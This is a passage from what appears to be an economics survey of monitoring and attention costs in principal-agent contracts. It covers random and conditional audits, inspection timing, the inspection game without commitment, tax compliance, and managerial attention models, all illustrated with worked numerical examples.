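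Below 1/2, the principal can get as close as she likes to the first best, here the wanted effort for just the minimum wage and no watching. She does so by offering an enormous bonus with a tiny probability. To see why the dividing line is at 1/2, let the lower score be −l, very close to zero, and the upper score h, very far away. The chance of a bonus is about l/h, and its value to the agent must be proportional to 1/l. If his risk aversion is γ, the bonus itself must be proportional to (1/l)^(1/(1 − γ)). Multiplying the expected bonus cost by the watching cost gives an amount proportional to

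l^((1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)).

When γ is below 1/2, this product shrinks to zero as l does, and a suitable choice of h makes both costs shrink. There is no best contract, because a rarer and larger bonus is always cheaper. When γ is above 1/2, the product grows, so extreme bonuses are too expensive. Li and Yang's square-root agent has a coefficient of exactly 1/2, so neither result applies.

A ceiling on pay would rule out such a bonus, just as the minimum wage in this model rules out severe fines. The result is better read as a warning about the model than as advice to employers.

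For other kinds of utility, if a best contract exists, the principal needs at most three wages. She uses only one negative score, but her straight line might touch the net cost graph at several positive scores. If one of these provides too little incentive and another too much, she can use both, with probabilities chosen to provide exactly the incentive she needs.

A separate problem is that the calculation rules out only small reductions in effort. Take the middle row of the table, and suppose that effort a costs the agent a²/2 and the principal wants an effort of 1. If the agent drops to 0.5, his chance of the bonus falls from 16% to about 2.5%, and he loses about 0.29 in expected satisfaction. But his effort cost falls by 0.375, so he prefers the lower effort and the contract fails. If his effort cost were a⁶/6 instead, the same reduction would save him only about 0.16, and he would be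 better off keeping his effort at 1.

Georgiadis and Szentes prove that their contract works when the cost of effort rises steeply enough near the level the principal wants. In one of their simulations, with a risk aversion of 0.7, a marginal effort cost of a⁵ was steep enough for any target effort up to 1. They note that the difficulty disappears when the agent can only work or shirk, because there is only one deviation to prevent.

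### More ratings or stronger evidence

The two models differ in how the principal responds when attention becomes less costly. In Li and Yang's model with a charge per rating, she uses at least as many ratings when the charge falls. In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, she still offers only two wages when observation costs less, but she waits for stronger evidence before paying the bonus.

The two models lead to different contracts because only one lets the principal collect more data. Li and Yang take the data as given, so she can only decide which distinctions to preserve, as in a call centre with a fixed stock of recordings. Georgiadis and Szentes let her collect more data when the evidence is unclear, as a manager might keep sampling an employee's work until she has made up her mind. She therefore never has to pay an intermediate wage for an intermediate result.

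The single bonus depends on the principal being free to react to the evidence as it arrives. If the principal had to fix the watching time in advance, the final score would follow a bell curve and could take any value. Pay would then vary continuously above the minimum, much as in Mirrlees's model. But the single bonus does not depend on the exact form of the watching cost. Georgiadis and Szentes show that it also holds when extreme scores cost more than their squares, as long as the cost curves upward and its curvature does not fall as positive scores rise.

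A contract may have a single bonus for reasons other than attention costs. Even if information is free, a risk-neutral agent whose pay has both a floor and a ceiling should often receive one or the other. In a model by Oyer (2000), which Georgiadis and Szentes discuss, a risk-neutral agent receives one fixed bonus because pay may not fall as output rises and the evidence of effort is strongest at an intermediate output. Harris and Raviv (1979) derived a related contract in which the agent is paid from a set schedule if monitoring suggests that his action was acceptable, and otherwise receives a fixed, worse outcome, such as dismissal. How the contract changes when monitoring becomes cheaper would therefore be better evidence of an attention cost than the bonus itself.

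Both models also require the principal to commit. Once the agent has worked, Georgiadis and Szentes's principal would rather stop observing immediately and pay the base wage, and Li and Yang's would rather switch off the rating software and pay nothing.

Georgiadis and Szentes also consider a principal who starts with some free evidence, such as the firm's profits. If an optimal contract exists, she watches the agent only when the free evidence puts the score inside a certain interval, and then pays one of two wages. If the free evidence is very good or very bad, she doesn't watch and bases pay on that evidence.

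## When is it worth inspecting the agent's work?

A principal usually learns something without effort before she decides whether to inspect further. A lender hears from the borrower how his business went, and a manager sees whether a project succeeded. Neither has to inspect every case, so each needs a rule for choosing which ones to inspect.

### When a borrower says he cannot pay

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a lender who cannot see even the output without an audit. The return on the borrower's project depends only on luck, so he cannot shirk, but only he observes it, so he can lie about it. An audit reveals the return exactly, and the borrower pays for it. The contract states which returns trigger an audit and how much the borrower pays the lender in each case.

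The payment must be the same for every reported return that is not audited. Otherwise, the borrower would always claim the unaudited return with the smallest payment. When a return is audited, his payment plus the audit cost must be less than this fixed amount, or he would pay the fixed amount to avoid the audit.

Townsend then shows that the best contract calls for an audit only when the return is below some critical level. The borrower is risk-averse, so he most needs to pay less when his return is low, and he can pay less only if he submits to an audit. When his return is high, paying less would not be worth the cost of the audit.

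The result looks like ordinary debt. The borrower promises a fixed repayment, and the lender doesn't examine his books as long as he makes it. If he can't, he declares bankruptcy, and the lender has his books audited and accepts less. The same model explains why insurance policies have deductibles. With a deductible, the customer files a claim only when the loss is large, so the insurer checks only large losses.

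### Auditing some reports instead of all

Auditing every default often costs more than it needs to. Suppose a project returns 50 or 150 with equal probability, the borrower owes 50 after the low return and 90 after the high one, and an audit costs 10. If the lender audits every report of 50, the average cost is 5. Now suppose she audits such reports with probability a and takes everything from a borrower who lied. With a return of 150, he keeps 60 if he is honest. If he reports 50 instead, he keeps 100 when she doesn't audit and nothing when she does. He is honest as long as

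60 ≥ (1 − a) × 100,

so she needs to audit only 40% of the low reports, and the average cost falls to 2. Townsend proved that random audits can do better in a case with two returns, and called this "a major criticism" of his own fixed rule.

Random audits would fail under a debt contract if the return could take any value from 50 to 150. A borrower who owes 90 but has only 70 loses all 70 if he reports honestly. He would lose no more if he were caught reporting 50, so any chance of escaping an audit would tempt him to lie. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, call a contract efficient if the lender cannot collect more at some returns without collecting less at others or auditing more. They prove that an efficient contract uses non-random audits exactly when it brings in the same revenue as a debt contract.

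If the lender instead takes 50 plus 40% of anything above it, an honest borrower with more than 50 always has something to lose. Kattwinkel and Preusser's formula gives a 40% chance of an audit after a report of 50, 25% after 70, 16% after 90 and none after 150. In their model, the borrower first hands over everything he reports and may then get a refund. After a report of 70, he gets back 48 if an audit confirms it and nothing if there is no audit, because a liar would also collect a refund paid without an audit.

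An honest borrower would therefore be glad to be audited. Mookherjee and Png (1989) found the same in a general model of taxes and insurance, where the principal audits some reports at random and rewards people whose reports prove true. In *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, Fagart and Picard (1999) found that the insurer should pay verified claims more fully than unverified ones.

### Inspecting after poor output

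Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, studied hidden effort. The principal sees the output and can then pay to learn more about the agent's actions. In a variety of settings, her best policy is to inspect if and only if output falls below a critical level, even though she could inspect at random.

An invented example shows why. The agent's satisfaction from pay w is √w, and working reduces his satisfaction by 1. The project succeeds 80% of the time if he works and 40% if he shirks. An inspection costs the principal 6 and always reveals whether he worked. In the second row, she pays him the same wage if the project succeeds or if it fails despite his working.

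| What she inspects | Wage when he earns it | Expected pay | Expected inspection cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.25 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Every failure | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1.20 | 3.98 |
| Every success | 1.56 | 1.25 | 4.80 | 6.05 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |

Inspecting failures is the only policy that beats not inspecting at all. In Li and Yang's model, a unit of satisfaction given to the agent without an inspection adds the output's z-value to his incentive to work. Here the z-value is 1/2 for a success and −2 for a failure. If the principal inspects first, a shirker cannot collect the reward, so the same unit adds 1. An inspection therefore improves incentives most when the output is the weakest evidence of work.

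This argument holds only if high output is better evidence of effort than low output, which isn't true for a call-centre agent who hangs up on customers. The inspection must also cost the same and reveal the same amount at every level of output. Finally, a good finding must be strong enough evidence to earn the agent money, which it was not in the example by Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb.

The principal has little need to randomize because luck already partly determines whom she inspects. If she wants fewer inspections, she can lower the critical output below which she inspects. When only two outputs are possible, she can't adjust it this finely and may have to inspect a random share of the failures.

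Inspecting the lower tail of results is still optimal when the principal can also choose how much to spend on each inspection. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* (1992) finds that her spending should then fall as output rises, provided that extra spending has diminishing returns. But Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, argued that it can be optimal to investigate unusually good results as well as unusually bad ones.

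The rule can also reverse when the agent supplies the free information himself, because the principal should doubt reports that benefit him. Townsend's borrower gains by claiming a low return, but a patient waiting for a liver gains priority from test results that show severe illness. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, find that when agents can time their reports strategically, the principal should be more likely to ask for new evidence if earlier reports favoured the outcome the agent wants. The American liver-transplant system requires new test results every seven days for the sickest group, and every month to every year for the others. In Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, everyone wants the largest possible allocation, and the principal randomly audits people whose claims exceed a cutoff.

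### Rare checks with large stakes

If the principal can raise the stakes enough, she seems hardly to need inspections. Suppose that effort costs a risk-neutral agent 1, that an inspection costs 2 and is always accurate, and that the principal pays a bonus only when an inspection finds that the agent has worked. If she inspects with probability p, the bonus has to be 1/p. The agent's expected pay is always 1, and the principal's expected inspection cost is 2p. At p = 0.1, the bonus is 10 and the expected inspection cost is 0.2. At p = 0.01, the bonus is 100 and the expected inspection cost is 0.02. The principal can therefore get as close as she likes to the first best by inspecting less often and raising the bonus to match.

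*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) argues that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine, and get the same deterrence while spending less on police and courts. The state should therefore push the chance of conviction toward zero. If offenders are risk-averse, the case is stronger, because a small chance of a huge fine deters them more than a large chance of a small one. The argument fails if offenders like risk. Becker thought many do, because the American crime data he cites suggested that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence.

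For a similar reason, Holmstrom dismissed monitoring that has some chance of catching a shirker and never accuses an agent who worked. Even a small chance lets the principal approach the first best, so the case hardly differs from observing effort directly.

Mirrlees found that the principal may not need a monitor if she can punish the agent severely when output is extremely low. Suppose working lowers the agent's satisfaction by 1 unit, and output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if he works and 0 if he shirks. If she punishes output below −1, the punishment must lower his satisfaction by about 7.4 units to make work worthwhile, and an agent who works loses 0.17 units on average. If she punishes only output below −3, the punishment must be about 760 units, but an agent who works is so rarely punished that he loses only 0.02 units on average. She can make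 this average loss as small as she likes by making the punishment rarer and harsher.

### What keeps inspections from becoming rare

The most direct obstacle is a cap on pay. If the principal can pay no more than B, she has to inspect with probability at least 1/B. With a cap of 10, she has to check at least one time in ten. With a cap of 1.25, she has to check 80% of the time and spend 1.6 on inspections, which is more than the effort costs. Penalties are similarly limited when the agent has little to lose. Mirrlees's result requires unlimited punishments, and Townsend noted that the audit probability in his model could approach zero only if the borrower's utility had no lower bound.

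Risk aversion affects bonuses and fines differently. A rare bonus exposes even an agent who always works to risk. If he values pay w at √w and the principal inspects with probability p, the bonus has to be 1/p², which costs her 1/p on average. Her total cost, including inspection, is 1/p + 2p, which is lowest when she inspects about 71% of the time. Inspecting one time in ten would cost her 10.2 instead of 2.8. A fine after a perfect inspection puts no such risk on an agent who works, because he never pays it.

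False alarms remove that advantage. If the inspection is wrong one time in ten, a principal who inspects 10% of the time needs a fine of 12.5, and an agent who works pays it one time in a hundred. If she inspects 1% of the time, the fine is 125, and he pays it one time in a thousand. His average loss is 0.125 in both cases, but the standard deviation of his loss rises from about 1.2 to 4, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. Inspecting less often does not make the inspection more accurate, whereas in Mirrlees's example a more extreme output is stronger evidence of shirking, so false alarms become less of a problem.

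Large stakes also make the principal's promise harder to believe. When p = 0.01, inspecting after the agent has worked would cost her 2 and oblige her to pay him 100, so she would rather skip it. Pollrich (2017, *Mediated audits*) points out that it is very hard to monitor whether she is following a random audit policy. An agent who never receives the bonus can't easily tell whether he was unlucky or she didn't inspect as often as she promised.

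When inspections are delegated, a heavier punishment can weaken deterrence by lowering the highest intensity of monitoring that can be implemented. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) find this in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, which considers monitoring when misbehaviour is unobservable, as with doping in sport.

### Scheduled or surprise inspections

When the work continues for years, the principal must also decide when to inspect. Suppose the agent's work today affects the next inspection, but the effect halves with each year before that inspection. He works only if the expected effect is at least half its full size. With scheduled inspections, she has to inspect once a year. The incentive is then just strong enough on the day after an inspection and stronger than necessary for the rest of the year. If inspections are random, with the same probability every day, an average of about 0.69 a year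 is enough, because the incentive is never stronger than necessary.

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) derive when a regulator should inspect a firm that cares about its reputation, if inspections reveal the firm's current quality. If the regulator inspects only to provide incentives, she should do so at a constant random rate. If she mainly wants the information, for example to catch a safety hazard, she should schedule inspections, because a random one may come soon after the last, when she has little to learn. If both matter, each inspection should be followed by a "holiday", a fixed period in which she doesn't inspect the firm. When the holiday ends, she should inspect some firms immediately and the others at random times.

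American nursing homes respond to predictability as this theory suggests. Their inspections are usually unannounced but follow a rough schedule. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that making inspections unpredictable would increase effort as much as making them 10% more frequent, with little loss of information.

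*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) shows that the best timing can depend on the job. An agent works on a project until it ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and the principal fires him if an inspection shows that he shirked. If his main task is to achieve a breakthrough, shirking prolongs the project, so he expects to still be there when the inspector comes, and fixed dates deter him at the lowest cost. If his main task is to prevent a breakdown, such as when managing a bank's risks, shirking is likely to end the project early. A shirker then cares mostly about the near future, so an inspection that might come tomorrow worries him more than one on a known later date.

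These results assume that an inspection always detects past shirking. If inspections often miss shirking, a second one soon after the first will probably give the same result, so the principal should space them out. If they are unreliable enough, she should use fixed dates even for work that prevents breakdowns. Ball and Knoepfle also find, unlike Varas and colleagues, that fixed dates are generally best when the agent's work affects neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns. In Ball and Knoepfle's main model, evidence of shirking never disappears, so an agent who has already shirked has less reason to start working again, whereas in Varas and colleagues' reputation model his incentives do not depend on his past effort.

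A low cap on pay gives the principal a reason to inspect the work before it is finished. In *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the agent's total pay must lie between zero and a cap, and the principal can schedule one review. If the cap is high, she does best to wait until the end and pay for the final result. If it is low, she can use the rest of the job as a reward, since she has to leave the agent some rent to keep him working anyway. Depending on his score in the review, she dismisses him without pay, sets a hard target for the remaining period, sets an easier one, or pays him the maximum at once and lets him stop. A later review gives better evidence but leaves less of the job to use as a reward. A very early review is worse than none, because it reveals almost nothing and the cap prevents her from compensating for weak evidence with a huge bonus.

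## What happens when the principal cannot promise to pay attention?

Most of the contracts so far depend on the principal's promise to inspect the agent, which she would rather break. Once the agent has worked, inspecting him wastes money. But if he expects her to skip the inspection, he shirks, and if she expects him to shirk, the inspection is worth its cost again.

### The inspection game

Suppose the agent's wage is 5 and working costs him 1. An inspection costs the principal 0.5 and always reveals whether he worked. If it shows that he shirked, he forfeits the wage. He chooses whether to work and she chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice.

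If the agent works, he nets 4. If he shirks and the principal inspects with probability p, he expects 5(1 − p), so he is indifferent between working and shirking at p = 0.2. An inspection saves her 5 if he shirked and nothing if he worked, so it breaks even when he shirks with probability 0.1. In the only equilibrium, she inspects one time in five and he shirks one time in ten. She would stop inspecting if he shirked any less, leaving him no reason to work, and would always inspect if he shirked any more, in which case he would be better off working.

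If an inspection costs 1 instead, the principal still inspects with probability 0.2, because the agent's payoffs haven't changed. But she now needs a 20% chance of catching him shirking to make an inspection worthwhile, so he shirks twice as often. The next table assumes his work is worth 10 to her and compares her payoff with what she would get at the same wage if she could commit to inspecting one time in five.

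| Inspection cost | Chance she inspects | Chance he shirks | Her payoff | Her payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Doubling the inspection cost from 0.5 to 1 lowers the principal's payoff by 0.1 if she can commit and by 1.0 if she cannot. If an inspection costs more than 2.5, a principal who cannot commit does better not to hire the agent. The agent gains nothing from her inability to commit, since he nets 4 in every row.

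When each inspection costs 0.5, the principal spends an average of 0.1 on inspections and saves 0.1 in wages, so they bring her no direct profit. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) finds the same in a model of law enforcement. Without commitment, the principal monitors only if some infractions occur, and her expected loss is the same as under full monitoring, regardless of how much monitoring it takes to deter people. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, show that a player who buys information can end up with anything from what she could have earned without it to the full benefit of her better decisions. The inspecting principal gets the minimum, but because she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, a 20% chance of inspection is believable. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*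 (2026) uses this to design contracts that promise payments but not inspections.

### Why costlier tax audits mean more cheating

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, modelled the American tax authority as unable to commit to an audit policy. Economists following Becker had usually taken the chance of an audit as given. Two of the three had earlier let the authority announce an audit policy in advance, but they came to regard such announcements as "empty threats", because the authority would rather depart from its plan once the tax returns are in, and taxpayers know this.

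In the model, each taxpayer has either a high or a low income. Some taxpayers always report honestly, while strategic taxpayers cheat when they expect to gain from it. The authority sees only the reports and decides what share of the low-income reports to audit.

In an invented example, half of all taxpayers have high incomes, and half of those high earners are strategic. High earners owe 20 more than low earners, and the fine for cheating is another 20. A risk-neutral high earner who reports a low income saves 20 if he escapes an audit and loses 20 if he doesn't, so the authority has to audit half of the low reports to keep him indifferent between cheating and reporting honestly. If each audit costs 4, 22% of the strategic high earners cheat. If each costs 8, 50% do. The authority still audits half of the low reports, but there are more of them, so the share of all taxpayers it audits rises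 from 28% to 31%.

If an audit costs more than about 13.3, the authority does not audit, and every strategic high earner cheats. Exposing a cheat would bring in 40, but only a third of the low reports are false, so an audit would bring in about 13.3 on average.

A stranger result is that, in this example, the total amount of cheating stays the same when more taxpayers are strategic. If their share rises from 50% to 80%, with audits costing 4 each, the proportion of them who cheat when they have high incomes falls from 22% to 14%. Graetz and colleagues call this conclusion provocative and warn against basing policy on it. It could fail if the additional strategic taxpayers pushed the authority to its budget limit, because when the number of audits is limited, each cheat is less likely to be caught as more people cheat.

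### Contracts that give the principal a reason to audit

The wage and the fines were fixed in these examples. In Khalil (1991), *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, the principal designs the contract knowing that she will later audit only if doing so benefits her. The agent produces goods at a cost that only he knows, and she can audit that cost after production.

If the principal could not audit at all, an agent with low costs could earn a rent by claiming that his costs were high. The usual response is to order less from anyone who claims high costs, because a smaller order makes the lie less profitable. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, finds that a principal who can audit but cannot commit to it does the reverse, ordering more from a high-cost agent than she would if she knew his costs. She also audits more often than a principal who can commit.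 The agent earns no rent from his private information, whatever his costs are. The principal now trades efficient production against the amount of lying she has to tolerate, rather than against the agent's rent.

A larger order can reduce lying because it makes an audit more profitable. Suppose an agent's costs are either 1 or 2 per unit, and the principal pays whatever he says they are. If an audit exposes a lie, he repays the extra 1 per unit and a fine of 2. An audit costs her 1. On an order of 8 units, exposing a lie earns her 10, so she is willing to audit only if at least one high-cost claim in ten is false. On an order of 10 units, it earns her 12, so one in twelve is enough. The agent also gains more from lying on the larger order, so she has to audit 83% of high-cost claims instead of 80%.

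An insurer who can't promise to audit faces a similar problem when customers can exaggerate a loss but can't fake an accident. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* finds that some customers lie in equilibrium and that the best policy pays more than the customer lost when the loss is large and, on average, less when it is small. The higher payments plausibly serve the same purpose as Khalil's large orders, since they increase what the insurer saves by exposing a false claim.

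### A perfect test at no cost

With a per-bit attention cost, the inspection game has another equilibrium, which seems to remove the problem. If the principal is certain that the agent works, the mutual information between the agent's action and any test result is zero, so even a perfect test has no attention cost.

The principal expects the agent to work, so she learns nothing from the test and it has no attention cost. But the test would expose the agent if he shirked, so he works, which makes her belief correct and keeps the attention cost at zero. She therefore gets the first best however costly attention is. This happens because the formula bases the attention cost on what she expects to find, while the agent's incentive comes from what she would find if he did something unexpected.

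Ravid (2020) encountered this problem in *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, which models a seller who makes a single offer to an inattentive buyer. The buyer must attend to both the product's quality and the offer. An offer she never expects does not enter the entropy formula, so she can threaten to notice and reject it at no attention cost. The model therefore has many equilibria, and in many of them trade is efficient despite the attention cost.

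Ravid solves this by requiring that the buyer's behaviour also make sense if she gives every unexpected offer a tiny positive probability. That requirement rules out the efficient equilibria. If attending to offers is difficult, the buyer and seller never trade. If it is easy, only one equilibrium with trade remains, in which the buyer pays too much for bad products and too little for good ones.

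A tiny probability makes such a difference because the per-bit price makes rare events expensive to detect. Suppose the principal can refuse to pay the wage of 5 after seeing the test result, but wrongly refusing leaves her 5 worse off than paying. Suppose also that λ is 1 per bit. If she thinks the agent shirked with a 1% chance, a perfect test costs her 0.081 and saves her 0.05 on average. If the chance is 0.1%, the test costs 0.011 and saves 0.005. The cost per shirker caught rises from about 8 to about 11, and it keeps rising as shirking becomes rarer. Once she is 97% sure that the agent worked, she would not buy any test, even an imprecise one.

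An agent that reliable would have nothing to deter him from shirking, so he cannot be that reliable. With the free threat ruled out, he shirks at least 3.8% of the time in any equilibrium. At that rate, she refuses to pay him a fifth of the time when he shirks and almost never when he works. If λ doubles, the lowest rate of shirking is about 18%. Her chance of refusing to pay is still 20 percentage points higher when he shirks than when he works, because that gap keeps him indifferent between the two. As with the flat fee, raising λ increases shirking but leaves the deterrent unchanged.

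Denti and colleagues instead recommend a price that does not depend on the principal's beliefs. She pays for the *experiment*, which is defined by how likely each result is under each action. A flat inspection fee works this way, as do the cost function that Pomatto and colleagues derived and the test priced at even odds in the earlier examples. If a perfect test has a positive price, a principal who is certain that the agent worked won't buy it. The agent then has no reason to work, so there is no equilibrium in which he is certain to work. Replacing entropy with another measure of uncertainty would not have the same effect. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) notes that most research on rational inattention uses costs that depend on how far the results move a person's beliefs. Under such costs, any test is free for someone who is already certain, because no result can move her beliefs.

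The two solutions can disagree about who gains. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2023) compares them when the buyer already knows the quality and has to pay attention only to the offer. Under Ravid's refinement, the seller demands the whole surplus, leaving the buyer with nothing. If all information is costly, the buyer gets a positive surplus in any equilibrium with trade. Otherwise she would reject every offer without looking, to avoid the cost. Under Ravid's refinement, information is free when she is already certain of the offer, so she will look even if she has nothing to gain. For a principal who has to spend money on monitoring, it is more credible to assume that all information is costly.

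### When the agent cannot tell whether anyone is watching

In the inspection game, the agent knows how likely the principal is to look. Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, study an agent who has to infer this from how often the principal notices his work. Their example is a chief operating officer who regularly meets the head of a division. Attending the meetings takes her little effort compared with learning enough about the division to recognise a good decision. That knowledge fades when she is busy with other parts of the firm, and the division head cannot see whether she still has it. She also can't fake attention by praising him at random, because convincing praise has to mention details she would know only if she had been paying attention.

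The model represents the principal's knowledge as an *attention technology* that is either working or broken. The agent receives recognition at a rate of μ times his effort a while it works, and none while it is broken. Each recognition is worth b to him, and in the main version of the model this reward is purely psychological and costs the principal nothing. The technology breaks at rate γ, and she can repair it instantly for a cost of F. He sees neither the breakdown nor the repair.

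Effort costs him a²/2, so a little more of it costs him a per unit. If he believes with probability x that the technology works, that extra unit earns him μxb on average. He therefore chooses

a = μxb.

In the case that Halac and Prat plot, μ and γ are 1, b is 0.7, F is 0.09 and the principal discounts the future at a rate of 1%. Right after a recognition, the agent is certain that she is paying attention, and his effort is 0.7. His belief then changes at the rate

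−γx − x(1 − x)μa + (1 − x)q,

where q is the rate at which she repairs a broken technology. The first term reflects the chance that it has broken since he last heard from her. The second reflects her silence, because a manager who was paying attention would probably have noticed something by now. If she made no repairs, the chance of a breakdown would by itself halve his belief in 0.69 units of time, and the silence shortens this to 0.62.

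At first, the principal doesn't make repairs. The agent already believes that she is watching, so another recognition would gain her little. He can't believe that she repairs every breakdown immediately. If he did, his effort would stay at 0.7 whatever she did, and she could save the cost by not making repairs. As his belief and effort fall, a recognition becomes more valuable to her because it would restore both, and she eventually begins to repair breakdowns some of the time.

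Effort keeps falling there instead of levelling off. Her gain from a working technology is the rate at which it produces recognition multiplied by the value of being able to recognise him. While she is indifferent about repairs, this product must equal (γ + r)F, where r is her discount rate.

Suppose the manager's repairs kept the worker's effort constant from the moment she began making them. Just before that moment, the value of a recognition would have been almost the same, but recognition would have been more likely because his effort was higher. A repair would have been worth more than it cost, so she would have started sooner. The same argument rules out that earlier starting point. Halac and Prat show that effort must therefore keep falling after she starts making repairs. A manager who has put off a repair has no reason to make it unless she expects things to get worse.

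Eventually the repairs also become rarer, because otherwise the agent's belief could not keep falling. If the principal is very patient and F is close to the highest cost at which she makes any repairs, his effort falls toward zero during a long silence. Renewed attention then helps little, because an agent who hardly works gives her almost nothing to recognise.

If the principal mainly notices bad performance, effort stops declining once she starts making repairs. The agent's belief, his effort and the repair rate then stay constant until the next recognition. Recognition here means catching a mistake, which is more likely when effort is low. Just before she started making repairs, effort was higher and mistakes were rarer, so a working technology was less likely to produce recognition. She therefore had no reason to start sooner, and the argument against constant effort fails. The same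 happens when recognition is equally likely at any level of effort. Halac and Prat suggest that in maintenance and quality control the principal mainly notices bad performance, while in innovative jobs she looks for breakthroughs and effort keeps declining.

In the main model, the agent cares only about the present. Halac and Prat also used numerical methods to solve a version with a forward-looking agent, and found the same decline. Effort and repairs were higher than in the main model, because a forward-looking agent works partly to find out whether the principal is paying attention.

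Money does not fully solve the problem either. If the principal pays the bonus herself, she has less reason to pay attention. She might raise the bonus during a long silence, but she cannot keep effort at the efficient level. If she did, her payoff would be highest with a broken technology, since she would receive the full output and never pay for a bonus or a repair. She would then make no repairs, and the agent's belief that the technology works would keep falling. The bonus would have to grow without limit to offset this, and a principal who was paying attention would refuse to offer it.

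These results apply to equilibria in which the agent's belief changes smoothly between recognitions. There are other equilibria, such as ones in which the manager makes repairs only at fixed intervals, but Halac and Prat show that she does better in the smooth equilibrium than in any of them.

### Making attention believable

The principal can hire someone who has a stronger reason to inspect than she does. In the inspection game, suppose she pays an inspector 50 for every shirker he catches, and he bears the inspection cost of 0.5. He is willing to inspect once the agent shirks 1% of the time, so the agent shirks at that rate instead of 10%. The inspector still inspects one time in five, and his reward costs her only 0.1 on average. Her payoff is about 4.8, compared with 4.0 if she inspects herself and 4.9 if she could commit. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*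 (Strausz, 1997) found that a principal who cannot commit to monitoring gains by delegating it, because she can then give the monitor his own incentives.

In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) show that a government that puts a manager in charge of tax audits can do as well as if it had full commitment. The manager's pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. If the government kept control of the audits and committed to the same totals, it would do worse.

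Hiring an inspector creates opportunities for collusion. The agent has a wage of only 5 to lose, so he could shirk on purpose, let the inspector catch him and take a share of the inspector's reward of 50. A smaller reward would make it easier for a shirker to bribe the inspector to keep quiet. In *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't change this. Independent outside auditors therefore do better in their model.

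Pollrich proposes that the agent report his private information to a mediator, who selects a contract at random but does not inspect anything. The principal sees the contract but not the report, which limits what she learns before deciding whether to audit. She can therefore remain uncertain enough for an audit to be worthwhile. Letting the agent choose from a list of contracts generally does not work as well.

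An automatic rule removes the principal's choice about whether to pay attention. In Li and Yang's call centre, the agents don't have to wonder whether anyone will choose to listen, as long as nobody can switch off the rating software. Such a rule works less well when a person does the checking, because it can make her open a file but not read it carefully. It helps if the check has another use. Graetz and colleagues describe a programme in which the American tax authority audited randomly chosen taxpayers line by line, mainly to learn which returns to audit in future. This purpose gave the authority a reason to complete an audit even if it expected the taxpayer to be honest.

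In a repeated relationship, it also helps if the agent sees the same evidence as the principal. In Wolitzky's repeated model, one party makes claims and the other responds after seeing only a noisy signal of them. If both see a sufficiently informative signal, they can maintain a standard, because the first party can tell when the other fails to act on a bad signal, and that failure can end their cooperation. If only the responding party sees the signal, a wide range of strategies fail to deter excessive claims. An employer who shares performance reports with her staff lets them see whether she acts on those reports.

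The most direct remedy in Halac and Prat's model is to let the agent see whether the attention technology works. His effort then drops to zero as soon as it breaks, so the principal repairs it immediately if μb is at least (γ + r)F. In the case they plot, μb is 0.7 and (γ + r)F is about 0.09, so she would repair every breakdown and his effort would stay at 0.7. A firm can show its staff that it has bought software or appointed reviewers, but it is harder to show that a manager still understands their work, because that understanding depends on many related practices that workers cannot easily observe.

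## Can a principal gain by knowing less?

A high attention cost can help a principal who is otherwise too willing to monitor the agent, if what she learns would lead her to treat him in a way that weakens his incentive to perform well. This differs from the inspection game, where the principal does badly because she would rather not inspect.

A principal with full commitment who is free to ignore what she learns can't gain by knowing less, because she can keep the contract she would have used with less information. Ignorance helps only if she would later use the information and the agent, expecting this, would change his behaviour in a way that hurts her more than the information helps her.

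### Knowing too much to punish

A threat to dismiss an agent after poor results works only if the principal would carry it out. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making information about the agent's performance easier to get can make such threats less credible and weaken his incentives. In Crémer's model, as *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes it, the principal publicly chooses how accurately to monitor the agent's type, and the agent works to look able. The more accurately she monitors, the less he gains by working.

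Suppose half of all agents are talented, and at first nobody knows whether a particular agent is. A talented agent who works succeeds 80% of the time, while one who is untalented or shirks succeeds 20%. The principal then decides whether to keep the agent for a second job, in which only talent matters, or replace him with a newcomer. Being kept is worth 10 to the agent.

Suppose the principal sees only the result and expects the agent to work. After a success she thinks it 80% likely that he is talented, so she keeps him. After a failure she thinks it 20% likely, so she replaces him. Working raises his chance of success from 20% to 50%, which is worth 3 to him, so he works if his disutility from effort is less than 3.

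Now suppose that she also learns for certain, from a test, whether the agent is talented. She keeps a talented agent who failed, because once she knows his talent, his failure doesn't help her predict how he will do in the second job. She replaces an untalented agent who succeeded. Since the agent's results no longer affect whether she keeps him, he shirks.

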